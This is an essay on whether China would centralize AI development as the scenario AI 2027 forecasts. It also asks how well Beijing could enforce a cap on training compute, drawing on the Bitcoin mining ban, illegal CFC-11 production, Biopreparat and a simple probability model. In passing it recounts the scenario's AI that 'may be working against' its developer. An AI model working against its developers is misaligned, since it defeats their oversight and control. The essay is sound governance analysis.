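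Some of these differences could disappear, making AI more like the tasks China has centralized before. If an American company built AGI, Chinese planners would know it was possible, and perhaps roughly how to do it. If foreign chip restrictions left only enough compute for one serious training effort, competition would be much harder to sustain. Private investors might also give up on the laboratories. Even so, the precedents give little support to a merger within a year. The bomb took nine years from the first decision, and the lithography effort had been running for about six when Reuters described it.

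### Grading "China Wakes Up"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe China's change of course under the heading "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up", in enough detail to check. The merger in the story continues into 2027, so by December 2026 it should be well under way but not complete.

| Forecast | Evidence to December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The leader commits fully to a big push towards AGI | A strong national push on AI, mostly to spread its use; AGI gets one line in the Five-Year Plan | Partly right |
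| AI companies join an immediate information-sharing mechanism | Firms publish many methods by choice; no published rule makes them share the rest | Not seen |
| The best researchers begin to merge into one collective | Firms hire from one another, raise money separately and prepare stock market listings | Wrong so far |
| The state creates a central site at Tianwan | New data centres are going up in many regions, and no known site is close to the forecast size | Wrong so far |
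| Over 80% of new chips go to that site | Officials favour Huawei in chip production, but the chips go to many buyers | Wrong, though the state does intervene |

The first item is the hardest to grade. Xi's government no longer treats AI as a minor concern, and Kokotajlo and colleagues were right to expect this. But in their story, China's leader overcomes his dislike of software companies because of the race to AGI. The real government's main programme puts AI into manufacturing and services, which is much closer to what the fictional leader wanted before the race.

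Compulsory sharing has one partial parallel in China's rules on software vulnerabilities. Ding notes that these might oblige a laboratory to tell the government about flaws that a powerful AI model discovered, although it is unclear whom the rules cover. Such a report would help China's spies or its network defenders, but it would not reveal DeepSeek's training methods to Alibaba.

It is quite possible that Beijing has started a small secret laboratory, but that would not be the project in the forecast. In the scenario, the collective already has almost half of the country's AI compute in mid-2026. Real firms could hardly lose so many chips without their customers and investors noticing. The firms did complain of shortages in late 2026, but they also reported new orders and new models, and American restrictions explain much of the shortage.

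In March 2026, bettors on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put the chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalize AI research at 9%. The figure is only a rough guide to opinion, because the market was small, used play money and did not define "nationalize".

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, finds that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the forecast speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It assesses such things as test scores, revenue and AI agents, but it does not grade Chinese policy and stops before the point at which China "wakes up" in the scenario.

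### Late rather than wrong?

Kokotajlo and colleagues could use that 65% to defend the forecast. The scenario came out in April 2025, and in it the General Secretary changes his mind roughly 15 months later. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 15 months become 23, which would move his decision to about March 2027. The merger, due in mid-2027, would finish in autumn 2028. By that schedule, December 2026 is too early to judge the forecast wrong.

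The reply is reasonable, since the leader in the story reacts to AI progress and slower progress should delay his reaction. But political decisions do not move at the same speed as test scores. The delay may also be shrinking. The forecasting group FutureSearch (2026) shows that during 2025 two of the scenario's authors repeatedly pushed back their forecasts of when AI would match the best programmers, then in the first months of 2026 moved them earlier again.

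A bigger problem for the forecast is that Chinese officials have already had reasons for alarm. Anthropic's Mythos model drew wide attention in spring 2026 for its skill at hacking, and a Chinese standards committee has warned that AI has begun to improve itself. Beijing responded with tighter controls on talent and exports, work on safety standards and more pressure on chipmakers. If the scenario's merger were starting slowly, the firms would already be sharing information, since that is the easiest step and the one Kokotajlo and colleagues expected to happen immediately. For now the forecast looks wrong about both the form and the timing of China's response, although a worse shock could still change that.

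Several developments would support the authors' reply:

- Beijing gives one official or commission authority over several leading laboratories, as it gave Zhou's committee authority over the bomb.
- Regulators order developers to hand their training methods or unreleased weights to a shared body.
- Several developers stop publishing weights and papers within a few weeks of one another. One firm doing so would more likely be protecting its sales.
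- Well-known researchers leave different companies for the same organisation, or vanish from conferences and author lists at about the same time.
- DeepSeek and Moonshot cancel their share listings while companies in other industries go ahead, or the state buys enough votes to control them.
- Huawei postpones deliveries to ByteDance, Alibaba and the telephone operators in favour of one new customer.
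- Satellite images show a gigawatt-scale data centre with guarded housing and no obvious commercial user.

Other events would be much weaker evidence, because Beijing could restrict more researchers' travel, buy another 1% stake or add a paragraph on AGI to its next plan and still have a dozen laboratories competing for customers. An order to share methods would be stronger evidence than any of these, but probably also the hardest to see, because the government could give it by telephone and the firms would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders might learn of it only later, when rival companies' models began to improve in the same ways at the same time.

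## How well has China enforced bans on dispersed private activity?

As long as China's AI developers remain separate firms, limiting AI there depends on the state making many of them give up something profitable. No country has yet capped the size of training runs, so the evidence has to come from other bans. The closest comparison is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which outlawed a use of computing hardware. China also had to stamp out illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, and it got AI firms to switch off popular chatbot features.

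### The ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners run machines that guess numbers, and the first miner to find one that meets a set condition receives new bitcoins. Like AI chips, the machines fill warehouses, run day and night and use a lot of electricity. Analysts measure mining by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses, and hashrate is often given in exahashes per second (EH/s).

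In May 2021 a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and over the next few weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. In September the NDRC and other agencies banned new mining projects nationwide. Local governments had a reason to cooperate, because Beijing would consider their record on the ban when it assessed how well they saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

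The best evidence on what happened next comes from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and a pool can see the internet address of every miner connected to it. According to the centre's *Methodology*, a few pools added up their hashrate by country and sent it the totals. The centre assumed that the world's other miners were spread in the same way. Its sample covered only 32% to 38% of world hashrate, mostly from pools once headquartered in China.

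The table gives the centre's figures up to January 2022, when its map ends. The last two rows are estimates by Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Luxor uses a different method, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the centre's.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
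| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 (Luxor) | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 (Luxor) | 12.2% |

China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% to 46% before the ban, so the ban's effect has to be measured from 46%. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, points out that the share was already shrinking as mining grew in the United States and Kazakhstan.

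The zero for July and August is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *Bitcoin mining* (2022), doubts that China's miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in the single month before September. The centre thinks it more likely that many miners had kept working all summer behind foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be abroad, and switched to Chinese proxies once they felt safer. A distant proxy costs a miner money because a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing. The figures for Ireland and Germany fit this explanation. The centre knew of no significant mining in either country, yet together they appeared to have 9.2% of world hashrate in August 2021 and 5% in January 2022.

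World hashrate is much harder to fake than location. Fewer machines find winning numbers more slowly, and every win is recorded publicly, so anyone can estimate the total. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell by 38% in June 2021. If China still had 46% of the total at that point and mining elsewhere was steady, about four-fifths of its machines were switched off within weeks, which is impressive for an industry with so many owners.

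Miners then moved some of those machines abroad and restarted others in secret. The Cambridge figures imply that China was still mining at about 40 EH/s in January 2022, roughly half its level before the ban. Miners already had experience moving machines, having followed cheap rainy-season hydropower to Sichuan in 2020. Within months that year, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to under 10%.

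### Mining five years later

Nobody has measured Chinese mining well since then. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) calls the centre's own map outdated, and its 2024 survey of mining firms obtained no hashrate data from China. Luxor estimates each country's hashrate from pool data, sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) uses this method to put China at 115 EH/s in mid-2026, third behind the United States and Russia.

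If that is right, China's illegal miners make more guesses per second than its whole legal industry did in early 2021, though newer machines need much less electricity per guess. The firms in Cambridge's 2024 survey used 7.3 gigawatts for 268 EH/s. At that rate, 115 EH/s would take about 3 gigawatts, or perhaps 2 with more recent machines. AI 2027 gives its Centralized Development Zone 2 gigawatts in February 2027. The illegal miners may be using about as much power as the scenario's national megaproject, though spread over a great many sites.

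Much of this mining is probably in Xinjiang, a vast, thinly populated region with cheap energy. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that several people in the machine trade said dealers were shipping large batches there, but TheEnergyMag could not confirm this. In December 2025 officials inspected mines in the region. Jack Kong, a former mining executive, claimed that the officials had shut down at least 400,000 machines, removing about 100 EH/s of computing power.

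TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this claim against the hashrate of individual pools. Most of the fall came from pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led miners to switch off. Pools of Chinese origin also lost about 100 EH/s, but nearly all of it returned within days, and only one large pool stayed about 20 EH/s down. Luxor's estimate for China also fell by 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125, according to Philpot. Some miners may have switched off only until the inspectors left.

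TheEnergyMag adds that officials seem to have tolerated remote mines that kept quiet, until their owners began boasting on social media. Beijing wanted to save energy and keep people out of a risky currency, and a few gigawatts of hidden mining may not have been worth much effort to stop. The surviving mines are therefore weaker evidence of how strictly the state could enforce a ban than of what happens when enforcement becomes routine and leaders turn their attention elsewhere, which would be a danger for any AI limit meant to last for years.

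### How a city hid a mine

Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, had one of China's largest cryptocurrency mines, which its Party secretary, Xiao Yi, had helped to bring there. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany that arranged a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer" service centre, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country’s crypto mining ban* (2021). The centre turned out to be the mine. VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations*, citing Chinese media, reports that the company running it had more than 160,000 machines at one point, and that prosecutors said Xiao gave the company subsidies and had city departments falsify statistics and reclassify its electricity use. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets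 Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023).

The case shows how a local leader can hide a very large computing centre from Beijing for years. The electricity records would have revealed the mine, but the officials who kept them worked for the man protecting it. Most of this happened before the 2021 ban, when mining was officially unwelcome but not yet illegal everywhere, so it does not show that the ban failed. The leader's life sentence, though mainly a punishment for corruption, will also have made other local leaders more careful.

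BNN Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* reports that other miners posed as data researchers or storage facilities to stay open. China Daily reported that in November 2021 the NDRC made state-owned miners one of its main targets and threatened punitive electricity prices for anyone mining on cheap household power. As with the reactor makers and property developers, state ownership had not stopped miners from ignoring what Beijing wanted.

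### Illegal gas from eastern China

CFC-11 was once common in the foam that insulates refrigerators and buildings. Because it damages the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase it out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas, but the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 American scientists reported that the decline had slowed, which meant that emissions had been rising since about 2013 and that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

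In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase using measurements from two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded a spike whenever polluted air from the mainland passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and worked out which emissions on the ground would best explain the measurements.

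They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for about 40 to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The rest could have come from western China or other countries, since large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect such plumes. The method also could not identify the factories or the industry responsible.

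In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam, mainly because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes. One manufacturer said that local officials phoned him before the city's inspectors came, so that he could shut the factory and hide the workers. A few such interviews aren't enough to establish how common tip-offs were, but companies would have found it very hard to produce and sell thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year for so long if local inspectors had been doing their job.

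Emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park and colleagues (2021) used data from the same two stations to estimate the region's 2019 emissions at 5,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. That was about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and probably lower than before the illegal production began. Montzka and colleagues (2021) measured the air at remote sites around the world and found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000.

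Foreign measurements revealed the breach and later confirmed that it had largely ended, but it is less clear how much they helped to end it. Chinese authorities did close some illegal plants, and the timing of the fall in CFC-11 emissions is consistent with Beijing acting in response to the exposure. However, Park and colleagues found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they often produce alongside it, fell one to two years earlier than those of CFC-11. Production may therefore have started to decline in 2017, before the public exposure, perhaps because China was already closing many small polluting factories for other reasons.

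Scientists published the first evidence of the new CFC-11 emissions about five years after they began, and took another year to name the region responsible. Foam holds most of its gas for decades, so emissions reflect only part of what a factory has made. Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China's foam and other products held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than they would have without the illegal production. That gas is hard to recover, much as model weights can't be recalled once published.

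### Features that AI firms switched off

The AI industry's record looks much better. About 13 million students took China's university entrance exam in June 2025, and a student with a hidden phone could have photographed a question and asked a chatbot for the answer. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but refused to answer questions about a test paper. When users asked why, some chatbots replied that the restriction was meant to keep the exam fair.

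No official order is public, so the firms may have followed a private instruction or agreed among themselves that a cheating scandal would be bad for everyone. Either way, four fierce competitors restricted the same service at the same time. The evidence is mostly users' complaints and journalists' tests of the best-known apps, so it is largely unclear whether small apps did the same. It also covers only services that the firms run themselves. Alibaba had already published the weights of models that can read photographs, and anyone who had downloaded one could still use it during the examination.

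The restriction cost the firms little, since it lasted four days and affected a use of chatbots that earns almost nothing. New rules on human-like AI services required more of them. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, meant to stop people from becoming addicted to artificial companions or emotionally dependent on them, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Earlier that month, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents, which are characters that users design and talk to.

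Both firms met the deadline by removing the feature, which is a stronger response than adding a warning or an age check. But they had more than six months' notice, and neither depends on artificial companions for much of its income. Smaller firms that sell little else had more to lose by complying, and the two large firms' announcements don't show what the smaller ones did. When the same large firms had more at stake, over Nvidia chips, they cut their official purchases but kept looking for Nvidia's computing power abroad.

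### Which of these would a secret training run resemble?

The table compares the cases on four conditions that affect how easily a government can enforce a ban. The last row is a hypothetical case in which China has capped training compute and a developer wants to exceed the cap.

| Case | How many actors | How visible the activity is | Profit from cheating | Local officials' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
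| Bitcoin mining | Very many, often small | Heavy power use; machines with one obvious purpose | High when the price is high, and paid at once | Investment and sales of spare electricity |
| CFC-11 | Many foam makers, fewer producers | Easy to hide on the ground; measurable from abroad | Cheaper materials | Local jobs and factories |
| Examination shutdown | A few large apps | Anyone can test it | Almost none | Wanted a fair examination |
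| Human-like agents | Large platforms and smaller firms | Anyone can test it | Modest for platforms, high for specialist firms | Few |
| Secret training run | Few with enough chips | Heavy power use; purpose hidden | Possibly enormous | Prestige, investment, shares in the developer |

Inspectors could never have visited every shed with a cryptocurrency mining machine in it, but they would have far fewer sites to check for large AI training runs. Even a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take most of a year to reach the threshold in China's draft export rule. The roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country could fill at most 180 such clusters, few enough for inspectors to visit. Most of those chips already belong to well-known companies or sit in small, scattered centres.

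Large training runs are also harder to break up. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can spread a thousand of them over fifty sites with almost no loss. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so putting them far apart slows training. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, underground miners survived largely by keeping their operations small and scattered and using off-grid electricity. If so, the ban worked best against large sites, which a training cap would target, and the surviving hashrate understates how well Beijing could enforce such a cap.

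Power use is not a very reliable sign of a hidden AI cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts, including cooling. Xiao Yi concealed a mine with 160,000 machines for years, and if each machine used about a kilowatt, the mine drew more than ten times as much power. A cluster of Huawei's less efficient chips would draw more than the H100 cluster, but its power use would still look ordinary in a region full of data centres.

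Inspectors who get inside the building face a worse problem, because AI chips are legal and useful, and the same racks can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. A mining machine can only mine, so finding one is conclusive evidence, and a drum of CFC-11 is nearly as conclusive. Xiao's officials disguised a mine by calling it a supercomputer, but the operators of a secret AI cluster could truthfully call it a data centre. Inspectors would need records of what the chips had been doing and the skill to detect tampering with those records.

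A secret training run would resemble the CFC-11 case mainly in local protection. Chinese cities own stakes in AI developers and compete to host them, so a mayor might prefer not to know what a favoured firm was training. Wind carried CFC-11 out of the country to the monitoring station at Gosan, but AI has no equivalent of that station yet. A satellite might detect the heat from a training run, but that heat looks the same as the heat from running a chatbot. The scientists who traced the gas concluded in an article for The Conversation (2019) that treaties need long-term measurement to check that they are working.

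Fast detection also matters more for AI than it did for CFC-11. Five years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage to the ozone layer because the world noticed in time. A training run could finish in less than a year, and someone could then carry the weights out on a few disks. Inspectors who arrived later could punish the firm but might never find every copy.

A secret training run would involve the same companies as the chatbot features but have little else in common with them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot have offices, licences and founders whom officials can summon, and they have shown they will change a product within days. Regulators could check whether they had obeyed by opening the app. But if a firm used a forbidden model only for its own research, regulators would have no product to test.

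Engineers at a laboratory that exceeded the cap would know about it, however. A mine needs only a few technicians, but a large training run needs a skilled team, and in China such people often move to rival laboratories. A competitor that had kept to the cap would have a strong incentive to ask new recruits what their last employer was doing and to report the answer. The foam makers had no such competitors, since many firms in the trade were using the same banned gas.

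## How does the assumed structure change what Beijing could promise and enforce?

Catching a secret training run is only part of keeping an AI agreement. Suppose an agreement required China to halt all training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure in Beijing's draft export rule. China's leaders would have to accept the limit, order developers to obey it, monitor them, punish any that disobeyed, and prove to a suspicious foreign government that the limit was holding. A government can manage some of these five steps and fail at others, and at each step a single state project would cause different problems from a crowd of firms.

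### Five steps, two kinds of industry

The decision depends partly on the leaders' willingness, but the structure of the industry affects whose advice they hear. The head of a single national project would see them often and would lose most of his influence if they halted it. He might also be the only person who could tell them how dangerous its models were. Rival firms would give them several accounts, shaped by conflicting interests. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027, the American companies that have fallen behind OpenBrain push for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow it down. Chinese firms that had fallen behind DeepSeek might support a cap for the same reason.

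An order to cap compute is easiest to give to a single project, because its director already reports to the leaders. With a dozen firms, officials would need a written rule that specifies whether compute used to train a model on practice problems counts towards the cap, and whether a firm can stop just below the limit, rename the model and continue training. The internet regulator, the economic planners and the industry ministry would all have some claim to decide these points.

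The order would also need constant revision. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up the 80,000 Hours interview, quote Kokotajlo comparing a deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in continual contact, rather than two leaders signing a treaty and going home. That would be hard for a government that has never announced which ministry coordinates its AI policy. It would be easier with a single project under one political authority.

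Each structure has advantages for monitoring. Officials inside a state project could read its computer logs, but their careers might depend on its success, and there would be no competitor to contradict them. With many firms, the state would need a register of large computing clusters and notice of large training runs, and no published Chinese rule appears to require either. But rival firms would also watch one another, at no cost to the state.

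Punishment probably works better when there are many firms. Beijing can fine one developer, cut off its chips or close it down, and still have an AI industry. Closing its only project would end the whole effort, so the project's managers would have less reason to believe the threat. The leaders could sack the director, but the successor would inherit the same staff and the same reasons to continue the work.

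Proving compliance is the hardest step under either structure. If foreign inspectors find the chips idle at a single national site, they still don't know whether there is a second one. A private industry has many more sites to inspect, but it also leaves more evidence for outsiders. Firms that sell AI to the public keep invoices and have customers, lenders and sometimes foreign shareholders who would notice if tens of thousands of chips stopped earning money.

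### Breaches that nobody ordered

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes wrote the best-known account of why states break agreements, *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments mostly mean to keep the treaties they sign, since negotiating a treaty takes time and effort and a government can usually refuse one that doesn't suit it. They thought many breaches came from vague wording, the time it takes to change an economy, or a government's inability to do what it promised. Threatening such a government with sanctions does little good, while clearer rules, open reporting and technical help may do more.

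Their argument about ability applies most strongly to treaties that formally bind governments but depend on private behaviour. A government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests simply by stopping its own, since nobody else carries them out. A ban on an industrial gas works only if thousands of factory managers obey, and a government may pass the right law but lack the inspectors, laboratories or honest local officials to enforce it. The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China looks like a breach of this kind, though a state that tolerates cheating for long enough is at least partly unwilling to stop it.

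An AI limit would resemble the case of the gas if China's AI industry were made up of competing firms, and would be closer to that of the nuclear tests if it were a single state project. In the nuclear case, a breach almost certainly means that someone in authority wanted it.

If American intelligence found an undeclared cluster training a forbidden model in Guizhou, Washington's reaction would depend on how it believed China's AI effort was organized. If China had one national project, Beijing's claim that a rogue company was responsible would be hard to believe. If China had many developers, the claim might be true, and Washington would have no easy way to tell. An honest Chinese government could then lose the agreement over a breach it never ordered, while a dishonest one could run a secret laboratory under a company's name and blame the company when foreigners found it. Helping Beijing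 track chips would be a useful remedy only if the government were honest.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to Chayes and Chayes in 1996 that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. They expected more cheating and a greater need for punishment where a treaty requires a real sacrifice. A pause in AI training would require a very large sacrifice from a country that believed it was close to superintelligence. The starting assumption that a government which signs a treaty means to comply is therefore weaker for AI than for most of the treaties that support it. But the distinction between being unable and being unwilling to comply still holds despite their objection, and the structure of the industry changes this distinction most.

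### The programme behind a drug company

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It soon set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines, which secretly ran a large part of the world's biggest biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of staff in a network of institutes and factories. Some of the factories made ordinary products in peacetime and could switch to weapons when ordered.

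Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, would have met most of the criteria for a state megaproject. The state owned it, chose its purpose and controlled its secrets, so there were no private owners to find and restrain. This control put the Soviet leadership in an excellent position to keep its promise under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the leadership used it to break that promise. The convention had no inspection system. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for over a decade.

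The West learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British teams toured several sites in early 1991, after their hosts had had time to prepare. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992, the year Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

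Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), also suggests that a leader may not be able to end a state project just by ordering it to stop. He says that in 1990 he drafted a decree for Mikhail Gorbachev to sign that would end the weapons work, and that his superior slipped in a paragraph telling the organisation to keep its facilities ready for further production. If he is right, the managers of a wholly state-owned programme softened an order to stop before it reached them. This is one insider's recollection, and he had reasons to present himself well, but it fits the behaviour of the Chinese state companies that took years to give up their own reactors and property businesses.

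An AI megaproject would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it needs a great many chips and a lot of power, but it would be easier to restart. A germ factory that has destroyed its cultures and dismantled its equipment needs time to rebuild. A halted AI project still has its chips installed and its staff employed, and a copy of the weights is small enough to fit in a drawer. Beijing could order training to resume within days, with no founder, customer or court able to block it.

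AI development might even go faster after a pause than it would have without one. The AI Futures Project's follow-up to AI 2040, *additional research for plan a*, credits Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and the economy, with the objection that a slowdown stores up "dry tinder". If chips keep accumulating while an agreement forbids their most dangerous use, either side can turn all of them to that use once the agreement collapses. A state with its whole AI effort under one command could do this soonest.

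### Published weights and possible witnesses

Several private developers present the opposite problem, because a new agreement could not recall the weights they have already published. People who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards or use it to generate training data. A limit on new training could not prevent this, even with full compliance in Beijing. A firm that saw a limit coming might also hurry to publish whatever models it had, and China's draft export rule already creates an incentive to do so. The director of a secret national project would have no commercial reason to publish anything.

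The main advantage of having many firms is that a breach would be harder to keep secret, because engineers move between rivals. But the number of people who know about a breach matters less than whether they can talk about it. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, had thousands of witnesses and operated for about fifteen years before a senior one reached the West. Chinese AI researchers have far more opportunity to talk than Soviet biologists did, because they publish papers, change employers and have colleagues abroad. The travel restrictions of 2026 reduce that opportunity, and a researcher who told foreigners about a breach might be charged with leaking state secrets. Having many firms would therefore help Beijing detect a breach by one of them much more than it would help Washington detect a breach by Beijing.

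*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments agree early on measures against secrecy, such as tracking the location of all AI chips or banning data centres in bunkers and submarines, before any of them has much to hide. Such measures would help most against a state project, which could otherwise choose a site that is hard to inspect, whereas a company usually builds where land and electricity are cheap.

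### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that China's leadership keeps its word. If it controls a single project that always obeys, the limit holds with probability 0.9.

If eight independent firms replace the project, any one of them can break the limit. Suppose each would comply of its own accord with probability 0.95. All eight then comply with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66. The leadership must keep its word too, so the limit holds with probability 0.9 × 0.66, or 0.60.

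The state can also watch the firms. If it catches 80% of breaches in time to stop them, each firm has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance of breaking the limit and getting away with it. The general formula is

0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))^n

where p is the chance that a firm complies unprompted, d is the chance that the state stops a breach in time, and n is the number of firms. The product (1 − p)(1 − d) is the chance that one firm cheats successfully. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the firm does no harm, and raising the result to the power n gives the chance that none of them does.

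| Invented case | Calculation | Chance that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| One project that always obeys | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Eight firms, no monitoring | 0.9 × 0.95^8 | 0.60 |
| Eight firms, 80% of breaches stopped | 0.9 × 0.99^8 | 0.83 |
| Eight firms, 95% of breaches stopped | 0.9 × 0.9975^8 | 0.88 |
| Fifty firms, 80% of breaches stopped | 0.9 × 0.99^50 | 0.54 |

With eight firms, good monitoring recovers most of what the state loses by not having a single project. A foreign government that wanted China to comply with an AI limit would gain much more from helping Beijing find hidden clusters than from hoping for a merger. The last row is more worrying. Astral Codex Ten points out that chips and training methods improve every year, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university department's equipment. As that happens, n grows and the same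 monitoring becomes less effective.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the firms act independently. In practice they would have the same regulators, read the same news and watch one another. If all eight always made the same choice, the chance that everyone complied would be 0.95 instead of 0.66, and the limit would hold with probability 0.86 even without monitoring. The odds could also be worse than the formula suggests. One firm's cheating might persuade the others that complying is foolish, which would lower p for all of them, and a trick that fooled the inspectors at one data centre would probably fool them at the next.

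The example also favors the single project by assuming that it obeys perfectly, which Alibek's story gives some reason to doubt. If the project obeyed with probability 0.95, its figure would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, not far above the figure for eight well-monitored firms.

Worse, the example assumes in every row that the leadership has a 0.9 chance of keeping its word. A leader with a secret, obedient project can cheat more easily than one who would have to recruit a private company, and may be more tempted to. If that temptation lowered the chance from 0.90 to 0.83, the single project would lose its advantage over the eight firms in the third row. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but a drop of seven percentage points seems plausible.

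The formula also leaves out time. If the 1% chance of successful cheating applied to each firm every year, and the leadership decided only once, at the start, whether to comply, the probability that the limit would hold for ten years with eight firms would be 0.40. An agreement meant to last until 2040 would need much better monitoring than one meant to last for a few months.

### The treaties in AI 2027

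AI 2027 describes several attempts at an agreement. In August 2027, diplomats in Washington consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. They note that large data centres are easy to detect and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but the administration prefers to increase its lead. China, which is behind, makes overtures that produce no agreement.

The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down after it finds that its newest AI may be working against it. In the ending where it races on, the General Secretary offers large concessions in November 2027 in exchange for a treaty to pause development. He fears that advanced AI would let the United States overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him about China's own models. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when he is winning, and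 he refuses the offer. The outcome would be the same if DeepCent were eight companies, because Washington doesn't want a pause and so Beijing's power to enforce one never matters.

In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the two countries are level by December 2027 and the talks are more serious. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency. Both governments are already working on technical ways to check compliance. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the main problem is "not technical but political", since neither side wants to look as if it is giving in. But they add that neither side is convinced the technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. The assumed structure might matter a little here, because American officials who knew that all of China's best researchers worked in an isolated zone beside a nuclear plant would have particular reason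 to wonder what went on there.

The two countries' superintelligent AIs negotiate the treaty that finally succeeds, in July 2028. They design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the terms, along with chips that can run nothing else, and both countries begin to replace their old chips under international monitoring. The countries upgrade their data centres in step, so that neither gains by pulling out halfway. They don't have to find every chip, because once a supermajority of the chips on both sides runs the new AI, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat the machines that enforce it.

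This last feature makes the scenario's nationalized China very convenient. DeepCent's collective has 75% of the country's AI compute in August 2027, and its share has probably risen by the following summer, because nearly all new chips go to the central site. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't define a supermajority, but a single organisation can supply either two-thirds or three-quarters of the compute. Beijing only has to give one order and guard one main site while engineers change the chips.

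The real China would find it much harder to reach 75%. ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that there were about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, roughly a quarter of them smuggled. If Beijing could not find the smuggled chips, it would have to replace every legally imported and every Chinese-made chip to reach 75%, and about 89% of them to reach two-thirds. Those chips belong to internet platforms, telecom operators, cities and start-ups.

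To write the same treaty for this industry, the scenario would have to add a good deal:

- a register of chips, with a reason for the owners of smuggled ones to come forward, such as an amnesty or a free replacement
- a legal power to replace chips that private firms own, and money to compensate the firms
- a timetable that treats competitors alike, so that no firm loses its computing power while its rivals keep theirs
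- inspectors at dozens or hundreds of sites, instead of one team at Tianwan
- the cooperation of Malaysia and other countries where Chinese developers rent chips.

Beijing could probably do all of this, given time. The scenario allows several months, which looks short for an industry where some owners have hidden their purchases.

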